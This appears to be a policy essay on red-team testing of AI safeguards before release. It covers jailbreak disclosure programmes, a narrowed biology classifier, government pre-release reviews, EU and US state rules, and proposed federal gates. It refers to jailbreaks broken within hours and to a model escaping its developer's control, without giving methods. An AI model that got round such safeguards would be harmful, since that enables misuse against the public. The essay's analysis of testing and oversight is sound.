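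Disclosure programmes, by contrast, collect jailbreaks that people already have, including people who would never join a bounty with a confidentiality agreement and a fixed list of questions. Anthropic runs one for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. These programmes provide almost no evidence of how hard the safeguards are to break, because nobody knows how many people tried. They are useful because they shorten the time between someone finding a jailbreak and the developer starting to fix it.

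### When to test again

Continuous testing still needs occasional full tests, because a bounty may not reach the part of the product that has changed. In 2024, UK AISI listed events after release that could justify new tests, including major updates, new tools such as web search, the ability to process longer documents, and letting customers train the model further. The list also included outside developments, such as new methods for getting around safeguards.

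The safety case suggests some others. A launch in a new product or for a new group of users might mean the tested safeguards no longer match the ones in use. If other parts of an attack get easier, perhaps because laboratory equipment becomes cheaper, the same AI model could help more attempts succeed. A better open-weight model elsewhere might instead reduce the uplift and let a developer relax a safeguard that no longer achieves much.

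European rules include one of these triggers. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to repeat their whole risk process before significantly updating a model that poses systemic risks. A change to a classifier can matter just as much for misuse, but a developer might argue that it isn't an update to the model.

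### The August 2026 change to Fable 5's biology safeguards

Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Its tests suggested that the model could give a malicious user significant uplift, and useful and dangerous work in biology can look very similar. Making a live vaccine, for instance, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

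On 7 August, Anthropic announced a narrower classifier. The company had rewritten the rules that define which content to block, adding detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and asked internal and external experts for comments. It then produced new training data from those rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally blocked harmful and dual-use research. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 handed about 85% fewer biology requests to the less capable Opus 5. Patients asking about laboratory results and doctors with clinical questions benefited most, while professional biology research and drug development remained blocked.

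Anthropic handled this change sensibly. The broad block at launch kept the risk low while the company worked on a better one, and it repeated some of its tests before relaxing the block. But the tests it described measured whether the classifier recognises harmful requests, not how long a determined person would need to disguise one, which is a necessary input to an uplift model.

That figure matters because the biology update narrowed the safety margin, and a wide margin also helps against jailbreaks, as Anthropic had noted in June. Evading the new classifier may be as hard as before if it is much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Otherwise, attackers have more room to disguise what they want.

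In the invented example, cutting the time needed to evade the safeguards from three months to two would raise expected successes from 3 to about 5.3 a year. The AI model would then add about 3.3 successes a year, above the developer's limit of two. Anthropic's announcement doesn't suggest that the update had such an effect, but it also doesn't report any hours of red teaming on the new classifier or name any outside tester who had attacked it.

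Developers will face this choice often, because customers push for looser safeguards. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of its interruptions. When Anthropic released its next models on 1 September, it said some users would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Before a change of that size, a developer could give the same testers the old and new classifiers, without telling them which is which, and compare how long they take to break each one.

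## Who can stop a release

As of December 2026, developers usually decide alone whether a failed safeguard test delays a launch. The US government has intervened at least twice this year, using export controls against Claude Fable 5 and asking OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. At the time, it had not published what either model's safeguards needed to withstand. European regulators can now have a model withdrawn, but neither European nor American law specifies a red-team result that would keep a model off the market.

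### Testing by agreement

AISI can tell a developer that its safeguards are broken, but it can't order the developer to fix them. Britain has no general AI law, and the business magazine Raconteur describes the institute's findings as nonbinding. CAISI also tests by agreement. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes CAISI's arrangements with major developers as voluntary pre-release evaluations focused on cyber, biological and chemical risks.

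According to Raconteur, OpenAI and Anthropic have both objected that the US and UK institutes don't use standardised tests. The lack of standardisation would matter more if the tests could stop a launch, because the same safeguards might pass in one country and fail in the other.

The White House has a separate accord with six companies. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. They also aim to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding". The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and none of the published commitments lets an auditor delay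 a launch.

### The June order and the approvals that followed

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI on 2 June, a week before Fable 5 came out. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) reports that developers may give the government access to "covered frontier models" up to 30 days before wider release. These are systems with particularly advanced cyber capabilities, which qualify based on a classified benchmark, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) says the National Security Agency administers the benchmark.

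That benchmark is a capability test, so it doesn't show whether a model's safeguards hold.

An earlier draft of the order had a 90-day window. The Washington Times (2026) reports that companies feared it would delay products or stop them from sharing models with allied countries' testers. The final order also disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (quoted in Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*).

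In practice, the government has gone further. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners, saying it did so at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch by 8 July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that such requests are voluntary in name only, since every developer had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank is a firm critic of this administration, but OpenAI's announcement confirms the request, and the company would have had good reason to comply.

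In early August, the administration reportedly finished the framework that the order required, but didn't publish it. A developer therefore can't design its safeguards to meet the standard, and outsiders can't tell whether the government held two companies to the same standard.

Members of Congress have asked for the missing details. The Office of Congressman Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026) describes a June letter from two Democrats and two Republicans about the Fable 5 decision. They asked what "evidentiary thresholds" the Commerce Department had applied, according to Capitol Releases. In August, the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) asked which officials decide on releases, under what legal authority, and whether independent experts can take part.

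### The request to keep models from AISI

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Three days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to give the new models to AISI until US authorities had tested them. Politico's sources said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". Neither company had answered Kelly's request for confirmation when the article appeared.

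Reviewing American models first could make sense if officials worry about a new cyber capability leaking. But AISI has published more than CAISI about how long safeguards last, so a policy that shortens AISI's testing window also reduces what the public learns. Companies had feared this outcome when the draft order set a 90-day window, though the final order shortened that window to 30 days.

AISI still has some access, since it published cyber tests of GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December. Neither government appears to have announced an end to the policy, so it is unclear whether AISI will get the next models early enough for its findings to affect a launch.

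### What the EU, California and New York require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing. It doesn't set a minimum testing time or require testers from outside the company. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

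Developers that sign the Act's code of practice agree to use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or a proper search finds nobody suitable. They also agree to go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. The code therefore requires a kind of pass, but each developer writes its own criteria. A developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

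California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, a report that includes how far outside evaluators were involved. They can lawfully report that no outside evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and now closely follows California's law. The version the legislature first passed would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban.

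CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks. These frameworks can have some force because California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own. If a developer promised in its framework to withhold any model that testers jailbroke within 200 hours, releasing such a model would be illegal. But the risk of a fine also gives developers a reason to avoid such specific promises.

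These laws are also poorly suited to universal jailbreaks. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that both states define catastrophic risk by the harm from a "single incident", while a federal draft this year did not. A published jailbreak might enable hundreds of separate attacks, each too small to meet the states' definition.

| Arrangement | Safeguard testing | Outside testers | Pass before release |
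|---|---|---|---|
| AISI and CAISI agreements | Voluntary | The institutes, if the developer agrees | No |
| US order of 2 June | Voluntary early access | Government agencies, if the developer agrees | No |
| EU AI Act | Required, as adversarial testing | Not required | No fixed result |
| EU code of practice, for signatories | Required | Required, with exceptions | Developer must judge the risk acceptable |
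| California's SB 53 | Developer must explain its approach | Developer must disclose their role | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developer must explain its approach | Not required | No |

### Proposals for a federal rule

Three bills before Congress would go further. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). None would override stronger state laws.

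Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Licensed private organisations, not government staff, would do the testing. Schiff had already argued in September for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026).

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or public use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) also describes emergency powers for models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Those powers would take effect almost at once, and most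 other provisions after 18 months.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act relies on private verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standard. Trahan wrote the July version with the Republican Jay Obernolte. Fathom, a group that supported that version, said it called for "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk". *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the July version left the minimum requirements for an assessment to a new official. That official could have required a red-team test with a strict pass condition, or accepted a review of the developer's documents.

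Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a fourth approach in November in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies. The government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These last two measures deal mainly with how fast AI develops, and a customer's ability to jailbreak a finished product would not trigger either of them.

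| Proposal | Who tests | What could stop a release | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | No approval | The regulator has to be satisfied |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators | Commerce Secretary's decision | Government-set standards; "serious and immediate danger" for emergency orders |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers | Government order against a dangerous model | No binding federal safety standard |
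| Amodei's November plan | Outside testers and embedded evaluators | Government power centres on risky training | No jailbreak threshold |

None of these yet sets a minimum number of hours that a safeguard must last. The MONITOR Act differs from the others in what happens if testers run out of time, as AISI did in its first tests of Fable 5. An unfinished test keeps a model off the market if release needs approval, but not if the government has to issue an order to block release.

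The wording of the threshold can matter just as much. In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

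Suppose testers find a universal jailbreak for biology in 40 hours, a week before launch. The model fails the requirement in the worked example. But the government might be unable to show an imminent risk, since no attacker has the jailbreak yet and a novice would need months to use it. An imminence standard could therefore prevent the government from acting while the jailbreak would still be easy to fix.

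Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that Anthropic's draft bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic said it would revise the bill after similar criticism from other safety advocates.

### Leaving the decision to developers

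Developers know their own safeguards best and can sometimes fix a flaw before a regulator could hold a hearing. Some have also delayed or restricted launches without being ordered to, as OpenAI did with Astra and Anthropic did with Mythos.

The Fable 5 case also shows how disruptive a government mistake could be. If Anthropic's account is right, customers lost access to the model for 18 days over answers that weaker models could give.

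These are good reasons not to let officials improvise, but weaker reasons to trust every developer, because the companies that delayed launches are among the most cautious. SpaceXAI was already selling Grok 4.5 when FAR.AI cheaply broke its safeguards, using mostly public jailbreaks that the company could have tried before launch. People harmed in an attack also have no say in how much risk the developer accepts.

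### Publishing results without a veto

A middle option is to require outside tests and publish the results, but let the developer decide whether to launch. Customers could then compare products, and a court could later ask why a company had released a model whose safeguards testers had broken within hours. The July FRONTIER Act would have required developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deployed a new model, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026).

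This option may also produce better tests. OpenAI gave AISI deep access in 2025, when every jailbreak helped improve the product. If those jailbreaks could have blocked GPT-5, OpenAI would have had a reason to give AISI less help. A law could force companies to provide access, but it's hard to force engineers to say openly where they think the weak spots are.

Publishing test results works less well when the people at risk aren't the customers. A software company choosing a coding assistant may care about price and speed. Strong biological safeguards don't benefit that company, and they occasionally cause false alarms. A bad result would embarrass the developer, but launching could still be profitable.

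### The case for a binding gate

A gate would impose consequences on any company that ignored a failed test. This would mostly remove Anthropic's worry that less careful rivals in the same country would carry on if it paused.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told Senate leaders in a September letter that audits must be mandatory and independent, and that the government should set the standards. FAR.AI, one of the signatories, tests models for a living, so it would benefit from more testing, but it has also seen how developers treat findings they are free to ignore.

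Developers have their own reason to want a formal release test, because the government has already shown that it can remove a model from the market without one. After the Fable 5 case, Anthropic wrote that government involvement needs "a durable, transparent process". Under such a process, a developer that met a published pass condition could challenge an order based on an official's impression that the safeguards were weak.

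The same process would also have to limit the government. The Center for American Progress warns that a president with secret control over releases could give one political party early access to a model, or favour a company his family had invested in. It wants mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a way for Congress to overturn a restriction. An early draft of the Obernolte-Trahan bill would have let attorneys general ask a court to block a model that a verifier found too dangerous, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. Going to court is slower, but a judge would at least make the government show its evidence.

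### Who would benefit from the rules

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, the adviser who had defended the Fable 5 order, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes its regulator to serve its own interests. Large developers can afford months of red teaming, but a new competitor might not. Large developers also have influence over the rules. Anthropic, for example, says it worked closely with the government for ten weeks as officials developed the approach in the June order.

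A narrow law would partly answer this objection. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, only about five companies would have needed continuing verification under the July FRONTIER Act, so most startups would have been unaffected. A startup that reached the frontier would still face the cost, but its model would be as dangerous as any other frontier model.

Capture could also make a gate too weak, which seems the more serious danger for a safeguard test. Under Anthropic's October draft, developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, but the evaluators would still want to be hired again.

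### What a delay would cost

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and Fable 5.1 on 1 September, 84 days apart. A 30-day review of each version would take up more than a third of that time, and a 90-day review would still be running when the next version was ready. Reviewers would need a faster procedure for small updates and a rule for deciding which updates are small.

Delay can also help attackers. Open models trail closed ones by four to seven months on AISI's cyber tests. During that time, defenders can use a well-guarded model to find and fix flaws before attackers get an unguarded model of similar strength. A 30-day wait would use up a seventh to a quarter of that lead. The loss is smaller if trusted defenders get access during the review. But according to The Washington Times, the review window under the June order comes before developers share a model with other trusted partners.

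A fixed deadline would limit these costs, provided that the reviewers can do the work in time.

### Too few testers

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a release gate is only as binding as CAISI's capacity allows. It adds that because there are roughly five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new market of private assessors.

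As a rough estimate, suppose five developers each release four major models a year, and each of those 20 models needs four specialists for six weeks in each of three domains (biology, chemistry and cyber). Without retests, that comes to 1,440 person-weeks, or about 31 people working full time. At $250,000 each, they would cost nearly $8 million a year, most of the roughly $10 million that CAISI is due to receive in 2026. A government could easily afford this, but CAISI couldn't do it on its current budget.

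Qualified testers may be harder to find than funding. They would need to be as skilled as the attackers who find jailbreaks that thousands of others miss, and developers compete to hire the same people. The White House accord adds to the demand, since six companies have to find auditors by the end of the month. A shortage would first weaken the EU code's rule, which has an exception for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator.

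The Washington Examiner article gives a different reason for using private verifiers: the necessary tests don't exist yet, and competing organisations might develop them faster. It is plausible that competition would speed up the invention of methods, but companies that can choose among verifiers may prefer the one with the easiest test. The regulator should therefore still set the pass condition and measure how often each verifier misses planted flaws.

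### False confidence in a certificate

Once a government approves a model, hospitals and banks may stop checking it themselves, even if the developer later changes the safeguards, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology block. An approval should therefore name the version and threat actor it covers, and lapse when the developer changes the safeguards in a way that could make them easier to break.

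Developers might also use a certificate as a defence in court. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that the other duties would get their force from liability for severe harm, with "no blanket safe harbor". If passing the test protected a developer from lawsuits, the developer would have little reason to keep looking for jailbreaks afterwards. A developer that remained liable could launch the model after passing, but would still have to pay for harm caused by a weakness the testers had missed.
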